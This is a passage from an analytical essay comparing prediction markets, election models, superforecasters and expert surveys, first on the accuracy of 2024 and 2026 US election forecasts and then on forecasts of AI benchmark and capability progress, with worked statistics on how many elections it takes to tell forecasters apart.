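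In a test with an imaginary trader, betting on a model's forecasts never made money against the market on who would win the presidency, but with some models it did so convincingly in less visible races. Profits depended on how much risk the trader would accept, but the ranking of the forecasters stayed the same across a wide range of assumptions. Barnard College's *Professor Rajiv Sethi Publishes New Research* (2025) describes the races where models beat the market as having fewer participants, whereas many informed people were betting on the presidency.

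This agrees with what Crane and Strumpf found in Kalshi's thinly traded House districts, where FiveThirtyEight's model also won. The two studies use different exchanges but the same election and some of the same models, so the second only partly confirms the first. Gelman also thinks *The Economist*'s model would have done better if its team had adopted a colleague's proposal, so one team's decision can change the result.

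Models have an advantage in obscure races. A House district with no polls still has a voting history, an incumbent and fundraising reports, and a model can process all 435 districts as easily as one.

Beyond some minimum, more money in a market may not make its prices more accurate. The finance researcher Paul Tetlock (2008), who is not the Philip Tetlock of the Good Judgment Project, studied short-term contracts on sports and financial events at an exchange called TradeSports. Prices in the more liquid markets were no closer to the outcomes than prices in the less liquid ones, and were sometimes further away. One explanation is that some traders leave offers standing without considering that whoever accepts them may know more. These offers make the market more liquid but slow the price's response to news.

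Big political markets also attract partisans. Asterisk cites the 2020 election, when the betting site MyBookie gave Trump a 53% chance of re-election but had Biden at 69% in Wisconsin, 66% in Pennsylvania and 60% in Arizona. The national and state odds could hardly both be right. On PredictIt in late November, most of the money against Biden was on Trump winning by at least 280 electoral votes, at up to 9 cents a contract, although this was already impossible. Asterisk argues that partisans crowd into the most visible market and leave the smaller ones to careful bettors. The smaller markets' prices made more sense in 2020, but in 2024 the presidential market was the hardest to beat.

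A limit on each trader's stake, such as PredictIt's $850 cap, stops careful traders from correcting large errors, but it also stops anyone from dominating the price as Théo may have done. PredictIt was less accurate than Polymarket in 2022. For 2024, it trailed the other markets in Crane and Strumpf's ranking but was the most accurate exchange in Clinton and Huang's study. PredictIt also had high fees and an unusual set of users. According to firstsigma, people who bet on Hillary Clinton in 2016 lost heavily and left the site, while Trump's backers won and stayed. We can't separate the cap's effect on accuracy from the effects of these other differences.

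Polymarket has no such cap, and a small share of accounts does most of the trading. By August 10, 2026, 39,820 wallets had bet there on that year's congressional races. The top 1%, about 400 wallets, accounted for 68% of the volume, and ten wallets for 17%. In 2024 the top 1% accounted for 83% of the volume. One person can own several wallets, so the true concentration may be higher.

Trading concentrated in a few accounts isn't necessarily alarming, because the marginal-trader hypothesis holds that a small group of active traders can keep prices accurate. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective concedes that the big accounts might belong to excellent forecasters. Its report describes who traded but doesn't compare the accuracy of concentrated markets with that of others.

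Concentration is a greater worry when the market is also thin. On Polymarket, 87% of the congressional markets had drawn less than $10,000. In 69% of those where the researchers could see current offers, a $100 bet would have moved the price by 5 cents or more. Such a price may just be the last trader's opinion. Much more money arrived later, and Reuters put the total wagered on the midterms at over $1.48 billion. But the money tends to go to the same few races. As of August, 50 of the 470 seats accounted for 95% of Kalshi's volume on individual races.

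### Why a distant favourite is too cheap

Some errors in market prices are predictable, so a reader can correct for them. The most common is the favourite–longshot bias, in which bets on likely events cost too little and bets on unlikely events cost too much. The bias tends to be worse when settlement is far away, partly because a bet ties up money until then.

Suppose everyone agrees that a candidate has a 90% chance of winning an election a year from now. A savings account pays 5% a year, and the exchange pays no interest.

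1. The contract costs 88 cents. It will pay 90 cents on average, so it looks like a bargain.
2. But 88 cents in the savings account grows to 92.4 cents by the time of the election. Buying the contract is the worse choice, so nobody buys.
3. Buying becomes worthwhile only when the price falls below 0.90 / 1.05, or 85.7 cents. The price can therefore sit at 86 cents although everybody believes 90%.
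4. An error in the other direction is easier to correct. If the contract costs 91 cents, the opposite contract costs 9 cents and pays 10 cents on average. In the savings account, 9 cents would grow to only 9.45 cents, so people buy the opposite contract and push the price back down.

A trader who backs the favourite has to lock up most of a dollar, while one who backs the long shot locks up a few cents. The waiting cost therefore mostly discourages people who would bid up the favourite. The same calculation for other waiting times gives the range of prices that nobody has a reason to correct:

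| Time until settlement | Prices that can persist when everyone believes 90% |
|---|---|
| One week | 89.9 to 90.0 cents |
| Six months | 87.8 to 90.2 cents |
| One year | 85.7 to 90.5 cents |
| Three years | 77.7 to 91.4 cents |

*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) works out a more realistic version in which traders disagree. If waiting for the payout multiplies the required return by b, a trader buys a contract at price p only if they believe its probability is above p × b, and bets against it only if they believe the probability is below 1 − (1 − p) × b. Everyone in between stays out. When p is above 50%, more of those who stay out are potential buyers than potential sellers, so the price falls toward 50%.

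They then checked more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade, all on events that would not settle for at least about a month. Contracts at 80 cents paid off 87.4% of the time, and contracts at 20 cents paid off 15.3% of the time. In political markets the figures were 92.8% and 10.9%. This bias toward 50 cents was stronger when more than 100 days remained.

The need to tie up money probably explains only part of this. Buyers at 80 cents won 87.4% of the time, so they earned about 9% on average before fees, and 16% in politics. Those are high returns for a wait that was usually under a year. Page and Clemen mention other possible causes, such as people's tendency to overrate small chances, but they have no firm explanation for why prices were so much further off in politics.

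The bias persists on today's exchanges. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) found that Kalshi's prices become more accurate as closing time approaches, and that cheap contracts win too rarely for buyers to break even. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and estimated how far prices need to move away from 50% to match actual outcomes. The correction has the same form as the Good Judgment Project's, with a higher exponent making a forecast more extreme. For Kalshi contracts more than a month from settlement, the exponent averages 1.32, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of about 75%.

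For political contracts on Kalshi, the exponent at that distance is 1.73, which would turn a price of 70 cents into a probability of about 81%. It is even higher, at 1.83, between two days and a week before settlement. On Polymarket the political average is 1.31. Locking up money for three days costs almost nothing, so something else must be keeping Kalshi's prices too close to 50% that near to settlement. Le suggests that confident partisans place large bets on both sides, which cancel out.

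The two exchanges now pay interest on open positions, which should remove part of the cost of waiting. The size of the correction is also uncertain because thousands of political contracts depend on a handful of elections. If favourites happened to do well in those elections, prices would look too close to 50% afterwards even if they had been reasonable.

The bias can't explain the upsets of 2026, because correcting for it makes them look even less likely. If the usual correction applied to Brazil, Bolsonaro's chance of winning on the morning of the runoff was above 80%.

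| Feature of the contest | Effect on the price | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Many good polls | The price adds little, and departures from the polls can be wrong, as in 2022. In 2024 traders leaned the right way | Moderate. It covers many elections, but polls and prices seldom differ much |
| Few or poor polls | Traders may add something (Texas) or repeat a bad poll lead (Wisconsin) | Weak, because it rests on single contests |
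| Sudden, unusual news | Traders can react before modellers do | Weak to moderate. The reasoning is sound, but Gelman gives no scores |
| Money at stake | Models can beat the market in races that draw little trading. Beyond that, more money doesn't reliably help | Moderate for thin markets, from two studies of the 2024 election. Mixed for larger ones |
| Limit on each trader | Careful traders can't correct large errors, but nobody can dominate | Mixed, because it comes mostly from PredictIt, which differs in other ways |
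| Concentrated trading | Unclear in busy markets. In thin ones a single small bet can set the price | Good on who trades, weak on accuracy |
| Many days left | Favourites cost too little and long shots too much | Strong that the bias exists, moderate on its size and causes |
| Private information | Improves the price where a few people know the answer, which is rare for a vote count | Weak, mostly anecdotes |

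## Can a few elections show who forecasts better?

Most of the scores that separate markets, models and superforecasters come from two or three American elections. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, argue that this is far too few elections to rank anyone. They calculated that it would take anywhere from six presidential elections to more than a thousand to tell a good forecaster from a worse one.

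### A forecaster against a coin

In the simplest test by Grimmer and colleagues, a forecaster who is right with a fixed probability competes against a pundit who picks the winner by tossing a coin. They calculated how many elections must pass before the forecaster has a 95% chance of having made more correct calls than the pundit.

Suppose a forecaster is right 75% of the time, based on FiveThirtyEight having called three of the previous four presidential elections correctly, and a pundit guesses by flipping a coin. After one election, the forecaster leads only if the forecast was right and the coin was wrong, which happens 37.5% of the time. The pundit leads 12.5% of the time, and otherwise they tie. It takes 24 elections for the forecaster's chance of leading to pass 95%.

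| Share of elections the forecaster calls correctly | Elections until 95% likely to lead | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

Most of the assumptions favor the forecaster, whose skill never changes and whose elections are independent of one another. The assumption that the pundit tosses coins works against the forecaster, because it adds the pundit's luck to the comparison. If the forecaster only had to get more than half the calls right, the 95% mark would come after nine elections instead of 24, which would still take 36 years.

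Grimmer and colleagues then compared Brier scores. They imagined a perfect forecaster who knows that the favourite has an 89% chance of winning, which was FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020. After seven elections, this forecaster has a 95% chance of scoring better than a rival who always says 50%. Reaching the same 95% chance against a rival who always says 85% would take 2,588 years.

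### What the modellers replied

Andrew Gelman argued in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) that a coin flip is a poor benchmark for forecasters. Nobody would have used one to predict the 1984 or 1996 election, when the economy and the polls both pointed to the winner. He also objected to counting only wins and losses, because forecasters predict margins too, and these carry more information.

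Grimmer and colleagues stood by their position, replying that a forecaster who started in 1980 and called 85% of elections correctly could not, on average, be shown to do better than a coin flip until 2028.

Morris, then at FiveThirtyEight, pointed out that random guesses ignore the fact that Wyoming votes Republican. He suggested a harder test, comparing forecasts with the assumption that each state will vote as it did last time. He too wanted to grade forecasts of vote shares. Rajiv Sethi suspected that a trader who treated the races as coin flips would lose "very substantial sums" on the exchanges.

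The modellers are right about the coin and right that margins help, but even with margins it can take many elections to show who forecasts better. Suppose one forecaster's errors in predicting vote share have a standard deviation of 2 points, another's have a standard deviation of 3, and the two sets of errors are unrelated. A common threshold for ruling out luck is a difference of two standard errors. If we compare the forecasters' squared errors, the expected difference reaches that threshold after about 31 elections, or 124 years at one election every four years.

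Gelman writes that accuracy can be used to rule out bad forecasts but not to choose among reasonable ones. He was helping with *The Economist*'s model at the time, and wrote that "there's just no way to know" whether it or any other model was the best.

### Sixty against fifty

Suppose a candidate's true chance of winning is 60%. One forecaster says 60% and another says 50%.

1. If the candidate wins, the first forecaster scores 0.16 and the second 0.25, so the better forecaster gains 0.09.
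2. If the candidate loses, the scores are 0.36 and 0.25, so the better forecaster loses 0.11.
3. On average the better forecaster gains 0.6 × 0.09 − 0.4 × 0.11, or 0.01 per election.
4. The two possible results are 0.20 apart, so the standard deviation of the gain is 0.20 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.098. Luck in a single election is about ten times as large as the skill.
5. Over n independent elections, the standard error of the average gain is 0.098/√n. The expected gain of 0.01 equals two standard errors when n is about 384.

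With one presidential election every four years, 384 elections would take 1,536 years. Even then, the measured gain would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. We would need about 770 elections for an 80% chance of reaching two standard errors.

The general formula, when one forecaster states the true chance t and the other is off by d, is

n = 16 × t(1 − t) / d²

Halving the difference between the forecasters quadruples the wait. For a true chance of 60%:

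| What the worse forecaster says | Independent elections for a two-standard-error gap |
|---|---|
| 55% | 1,536 |
| 50% | 384 |
| 80% | 96 |
| 90% | 43 |

Most disputes in this field are about differences in the first two rows. In 2024, Kalshi averaged about 57% for Trump, while the models averaged 50% to 51%. In 2026, Silver Bulletin and Polymarket were 6 points apart on the Senate.

### Why more races and more days add so little

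An obvious reply is that a presidential election is really 51 contests, and a midterm has 435 House districts as well as Senate races. Grimmer and colleagues answer with a formula for the uncertainty in a forecaster's measured accuracy:

variance = σ²(1 − ρ) / (N × T) + σ²ρ / T

N is the number of contests per election, T is the number of elections, and σ² is the variance of a single call. ρ is the correlation between calls in the same election, or how strongly errors in one state are associated with errors in another. Adding contests shrinks only the first term, while adding elections shrinks both.

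If ρ is 0.1, 50 states carry as much information as 8.5 independent contests, and 435 House districts carry as much as 9.8. Matching 384 independent contests would take 39 House elections, or 78 years.

In a more realistic version, they treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth, simulated thousands of years of elections from it with correlated state results, and counted how many elections its forecast needed to clearly beat four others. On state-by-state Brier scores, it took 17 elections to beat a forecast called The Cycle, 21 to beat *The Economist* and 22 to beat PredictIt's prices. It took 14 to beat even FiveThirtyEight's own outdated 2016 forecast.

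Telling the forecasts apart took longer using national electoral votes, and absolute error still didn't distinguish *The Economist*'s forecast after 1,000 simulated elections. The simulation can't establish which of these forecasts is best, because it assumes the answer. It does show that having 51 results per election doesn't shorten the wait from decades to years.

We could use results from House races, assuming that whoever forecasts those well will also forecast presidential races well. Grimmer and colleagues think this is a strong assumption, because a presidential race poses its own problems. The forecasters also change. FLIPR was new in 2026, Kalshi first listed election contracts in 2024, and FiveThirtyEight has closed, so nobody will ever score the same methods over even ten elections.

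Extra days of one campaign add less evidence than extra races do. If two forecasters say 60% and 50% every day for three months and the candidate wins, the gap between their squared errors is 0.09 every day, so the three-month average is the same as the gap after one day. This is why FiftyPlusOne's 95 straight daily wins over Kalshi are about as much evidence as two results.

Daily numbers can still help test whether a forecast moves sensibly as news arrives. *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (2021) did this for seven months of the 2020 campaign, using an automated trader that traded on PredictIt based on *The Economist*'s model. A combination of the model and the market outperformed either alone. That is encouraging for combining sources, but again it covers one election.

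### The 415 House districts

The largest single comparison from 2026 comes from the mathematics blogger Mark McClure. McClure (2026), in *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions*, scored both sources' forecasts from the day before the vote in 415 House districts. Polymarket's Brier score was 0.0249 and that of Silver's model 0.0285. (Both numbers are tiny because most districts are safe for one party.)

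McClure used a method called the bootstrap to test whether the gap of 0.0036 could be luck. A computer draws 415 districts at random from the list, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap. It does this 100,000 times. The spread of the results gives a standard error of 0.0024, so the gap is about 1.5 standard errors. If the two sources were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by luck about one time in eight. McClure concludes that Polymarket had an advantage in this election, though not a decisive one.

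Even that is probably a little too strong, because drawing districts one by one treats them as independent, and they may not be. In 289 of the 415 districts, the two sources' scores differed by less than 0.001, so the comparison depends on the other 126. The three largest gaps were all in North Carolina, and they seem to reflect one disagreement about the state rather than three separate ones.

Even a small correlation matters. If the score gaps in those 126 districts had a correlation of only 0.01 with one another, the standard error would grow by half, to about 0.0036. The average gap would then be one standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three.

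Whether the gaps are correlated depends on how the sources disagreed. If Polymarket was more Democratic than the model in most districts, a national polling error that understated Democrats would have helped it nearly everywhere. If the disagreements went in both directions, the effects would mostly cancel and McClure's figure would be about right. Resampling whole states instead of districts would account for the correlation within North Carolina, but no resampling of 2026 can account for the national error, because that year had only one.

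The missing districts might matter too. McClure had no Polymarket prices for four of them, and others had no final result by November 13. Undecided districts are usually close, and a forecast can gain or lose the most in close races.

### Same election, different winners

McClure's result is the opposite of what Morris found when he scored the same two sources on control of Congress.

| What to score (2026) | Silver Bulletin | Polymarket | Better score |
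|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the House, final forecast | 0.0016 | 0.003 | Silver Bulletin |
| Control of the Senate, final forecast | 0.032 | 0.056 | Silver Bulletin |
| 415 House districts, day before | 0.0285 | 0.0249 | Polymarket |

The arithmetic is correct, but each of the first two rows is based on one outcome. Someone who trusted the two sources equally beforehand should move from 50–50 to about 52–48 in favour of Silver Bulletin after the Senate result. The House result should move them by less than half a point. Morris, whose model came first on the House, says that very small differences in modelling could have put any of the outlets first.

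The result also depends on the time window. In the New York Times analysis that Political Wire quoted, markets became more accurate than forecasts only near the end. Morris's own scoring of individual House races shows nearly the reverse, with the markets slightly more accurate for much of the summer and his model catching up in the fall. The two analyses may cover different sets of races.

People also choose the measure that suits them. The day after the midterms, Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, wrote that market favourites had won 479 of the first 487 races. Nate Silver replied that the better models had been more confident in the result than the markets and "got there more quickly" (Boniello, 2026, *Nate Silver Brawls With Kalshi CEO Over Who Deserves Credit*). Mansour's measure counts a 51-cent favourite the same as a 99-cent one, while Silver's gives more credit for confidence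 in the side that won.

### Rules for a fair comparison

1. **Score the same questions at the same moment.** McClure dropped the four districts without Polymarket prices for both sources. A forecaster who can skip hard races will look better than one who can't.
2. **Fix the contests, dates and scoring rule before the vote.** In Princeton Election Consortium's *A Presidential/downticket prediction challenge*, a forecasting site proposed benchmarks ahead of an election and invited readers to suggest others. It also separated sites that describe the state of the race each day, which it would judge on their last day's numbers, from those that make explicit predictions.
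3. **Decide in advance what to do about late results.** In Good Judgment's comparison of 16 Senate races, the one undecided race could move both averages by more than the gap between them.
4. **Use a grader who isn't in the contest,** such as the Times. Good Judgment, FiftyPlusOne and Kalshi's chief executive all graded their own side.
5. **Include a simple baseline,** such as Morris's pundit who expects each state to repeat its last result. Two sources can differ by less than either differs from that.
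6. **State how far luck could move the answer,** resampling whole states and, once there are enough of them, whole elections.

Another problem is that forecasters know someone will rank them. Honest forecasts get the best Brier score on average, but they don't give a forecaster the best chance of coming first. Suppose five forecasters all believe that a candidate has a 60% chance of winning. If they all say so, each has a one-in-five chance of winning a tiebreak. If one says 90% instead, their expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.33, but they come first whenever the candidate wins, which is 60% of the time. The top forecasters in single-election rankings therefore tend to be overconfident and lucky.

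*Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) studies a related problem with election forecasters in mind. Someone wants to hire only good forecasters, but forecasters see evidence arrive over time and may misreport it to look better than they are. The best hiring rule that involves no randomness judges a forecaster on a single prediction, made at a well-chosen time. This result is theoretical, so it doesn't tell a newspaper which day to pick, but it is a reason to doubt that averaging predictions from every day of a campaign makes a comparison more rigorous.

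### What a single result can expose

Large errors are much easier to detect. On the morning of the 2016 election, according to *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017), the forecasts left Donald Trump a 28% chance at FiveThirtyEight, 9% at The New York Times, 2% at The Huffington Post and 1% at the Princeton Election Consortium. Suppose a reader trusted all four equally. After Trump won, the reader's trust should be in those proportions:

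| Forecaster | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 25% | 70% |
| The New York Times | 25% | 22.5% |
| The Huffington Post | 25% | 5% |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 25% | 2.5% |

One election night was enough to discredit the two most confident forecasts, because a forecaster who says 99% is claiming to know a lot, and a single miss counts heavily against that claim. The result doesn't show that FiveThirtyEight's figure was right, since a forecaster who had said 50% would have done even better.

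Sam Wang, a co-founder of the Princeton Election Consortium, blamed state polls that were wrong in a way not seen in earlier presidential years. But estimating how wrong the polls might be is part of forecasting, so this describes the mistake more than it excuses it. Another modeller, who had given Clinton a 98% chance of winning, later wrote for the Center for Politics that marketing such forecasts to the general public is "at best a disservice".

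Some faults in a forecasting model can be found before anyone votes. In September 2020, FiveThirtyEight's model implied that if Trump won California, he would still have a 30% chance of losing the presidency. A Republican who wins California has almost certainly won in a landslide, so the model's correlations between states were too low. That summer, *The Economist*'s model gave Biden a 99% chance of winning the popular vote. Its modellers thought this was too high, looked for the cause, and found bugs in the code. Fixing them and raising the correlation between states lowered the figure only to 98%.

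A long enough record can also reveal a persistent lean. Crane and Strumpf cite a 2026 study by Eric Zitzewitz, which found no evidence in betting returns from 1880 to 2025 that markets overprice candidates of the left or the right. This suggests that the markets' recent Republican lean isn't permanent, although it doesn't rule out a lean that began ten years ago.

When two reasonable forecasts are only a few points apart, all that is left is to compare their assumptions. Gelman thinks a reader can have good reasons to prefer one, depending on how they see the election. Grimmer and colleagues are less hopeful. They think comparing assumptions helps rule out psychics and barn animals, but arguments about theory rarely settle disputes between serious forecasters.

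## How each kind of source has done on AI progress so far

Forecasters of AI progress have often missed by far more than the few points that separate rival election forecasts, so we can learn more about them from a handful of results than we can about election forecasters. In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters at the forecasting company Hypermind predicted AI scores on MATH, a benchmark of problems from high-school maths contests. The best model had solved about 7% of the problems when MATH came out that January. The superforecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%.

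They did somewhat better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They forecast that the best score would rise from 44% to 57%, and it reached 68%. The AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra recounts on the blog Planned Obsolescence that Steinhardt had been even more cautious than they were about MATH. The forecasts he registered a year later, for July 2023, were much more accurate. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile, meaning he had put 41% of his probability on lower scores, and the MMLU result fell at his 66th.

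Steinhardt's contest comes closest to comparing different kinds of source on the same AI questions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, and the Hypermind superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. They still underestimated it in the second year. But the contest covered only a few benchmarks and did not include real-money markets or simple trend lines. No study seems to have tested every kind of source on one list of AI questions, so the rest of the record comes from separate contests with different questions.

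### Superforecasters against specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and specialists, answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled, and superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on them. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be luck. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

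The AI questions look different. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's review of the settled questions, lists the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
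| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists forecast the four results better than the superforecasters, though neither group did well. The specialists gave each result between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, and a reader who had trusted both groups equally should now be more than 98% confident that the specialists had the better view of AI. But all four results depended on how fast language models improved after 2022. If they came from a single surprise, they count as about one question with a ratio near 3, and the reader should be about 75% confident.

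The results on the climate questions are a reason to stay nearer the lower figure. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, and specialists expected 0.60, but the actual figure was 0.01. The climate specialists were different people from the AI specialists, but both groups expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI and less accurate in climate technology.

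Individual participants of both kinds were also less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The institute scored the rules on all the questions together, so the result doesn't show that continuing the trend would have predicted the AI scores.

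### Researchers asked about milestones

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed 352 AI researchers on when AI would reach 32 milestones. Alexander graded the answers seven years later in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found no bias in either direction, with six milestones arriving earlier than predicted and six later. Only one milestone fell outside the range the researchers were 90% sure of. They had been confident that AI would have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then.

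Grace asked the same questions again in summer 2022, with 740 researchers, and this time the answers were bad.

| Milestone | Median date given in 2016 | Median date given in 2022 | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
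| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

The second group put some milestones years in the future when they had already happened. ChatGPT reached five others about three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years. In all, nine milestones came early, eight of them before the date by which the researchers had given them a 10% chance of happening.

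No milestone in the 2022 survey could have been late by 2023, because the earliest median date was 2024. Anyone who grades forecasts before their dates arrive will find early results and no late ones, even if the forecasters were perfectly calibrated. The useful measure is how many came early. If each of the 32 milestones had a 10% chance of arriving so soon, about three should have done so, but eight did. ChatGPT alone accounts for most of the excess, though.

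Alexander compared the dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys and found that the forecast for the typical milestone had moved three years later. A forecast based on firm knowledge of the future shouldn't move unless there is news, while a researcher who always says "about six years from now" would have moved it by six years. So the answers were roughly half forecast and half a habit of naming the same number of years. The 2016 answers looked so much better because that habit happened to suit 2016. Within the 2022 survey, the order in which researchers expected milestones to be reached had almost no relation to the actual order (a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2).

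The researchers' errors were fairly consistent by type of task. Cotra notes that after 2016, games and robotics progressed more slowly than the researchers had expected, while language and programming progressed faster. Their largest error has since been in mathematics. In 2016, the median researcher expected AI to take half a century to prove theorems worthy of a journal. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally verified proofs, and by October they had solved hundreds more.

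Another survey, in December 2024, asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous math questions with a million-dollar prize each. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

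### The standing panel since 2025

Since mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts about once a month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Its forecasts can be compared with results that have come in since. Todd's *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) collects many of these results after 18 months of tracking.

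| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), best score | 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), best score | 14% in 2026, 33% by 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
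| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves, or helps solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 | Apparently solved in September 2026, not yet formally validated |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* brought the FrontierMath medians to policymakers in February 2026, and AI passed the 2030 figure within about seven months. The LiveCodeBench Pro medians are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Todd gives an even higher figure, 53%, for the best score on that benchmark at the end of 2025.

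Benjamin Todd writes about AI timelines and sits on the panel, so he was partly grading his own answers. In August 2025 he forecast 32% for FrontierMath by the end of 2026. He calls this more bullish than most, which seems inconsistent with the medians in the table, so the two may come from different versions of the question. Overall, he ranks superforecasters and the public as the most pessimistic about AI progress, and says AI experts were closer but still underestimated its speed. He scored two of his five forecasts as clear misses, both far too low.

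As with the 2022 survey, most of the forecasts in the table were for dates that haven't arrived, so AI can already have beaten them but can't yet have fallen short. Todd's own median forecast for revenue at leading AI companies in 2026 was $225 billion, which he thinks may turn out to be too high, and a complete tally in January may include other forecasts that were too high. The forecasts in the table were still too low. For example, the best score on a benchmark can only go up, so FrontierMath will end 2026 far above the forecast.

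### Volunteers who followed AI closely

Forecasts are tested most cleanly when all the questions settle on the same day, as they did in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Around the start of 2025, it asked its readers to forecast the state of AI on December 31 of that year. The 421 respondents were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

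| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human experts' level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after OpenAI's o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking-contest problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
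| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high, which is a much better record than the superforecasters' in 2021. The respondents who were furthest off on Cybench mostly reasoned from how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend in scores. Many also assumed that AI companies would be reluctant to advertise hacking skills.

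That excuse doesn't apply to the revenue forecast. It was too low partly because respondents started from an old figure. But Epoch AI calculates that even starting from the correct $6.4 billion and assuming a threefold rise, the top of the growth range respondents had in mind, would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. Respondents gave a 60% chance to a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act on its own, and 30% for help with biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, about the same as saying 50% each time. Three questions is a very small sample, but the low biological forecast fits other evidence that Epoch AI cites, in which superforecasters and biologists badly underestimated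 how much AI could help a novice.

People with short AI timelines made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than people with longer ones. The longer-timeline group was very slightly more accurate, but the difference could be luck. So, at least based on this survey, a good record of forecasting benchmarks a year ahead is weak evidence about whose view of the next decade is right.

### Markets and crowds

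No one seems to have published accuracy scores for AI contracts on Polymarket or Kalshi, though there are several such studies of elections. Most published scores for AI forecasts come from Metaculus.

Vasco Grilo, a forecaster whose data Alexander uses, checked Metaculus forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. His baseline was Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates an event's probability from how often it has happened before. Metaculus beat the baseline by 1.25 points on all questions but by only 0.88 on those about AI, about 70% as much. AI may be harder to forecast, or Metaculus may ask harder questions about it. The site's forecasters also underestimated AI's chances in its own summer 2026 Cup.

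Manifold, the play-money exchange, had a market on the same FrontierMath question that AI Digest asked. *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* gave a 59% chance to scores above 50% and only 12% to the range from 40% to 45%, where the result fell. Splitting the probability evenly among the six ranges would have put about 17% there. The median forecast from AI Digest's volunteers was nearly exact. Very few people traded in the Manifold market, so its result is little evidence of how a busy market would have done.

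### Continuing the trend

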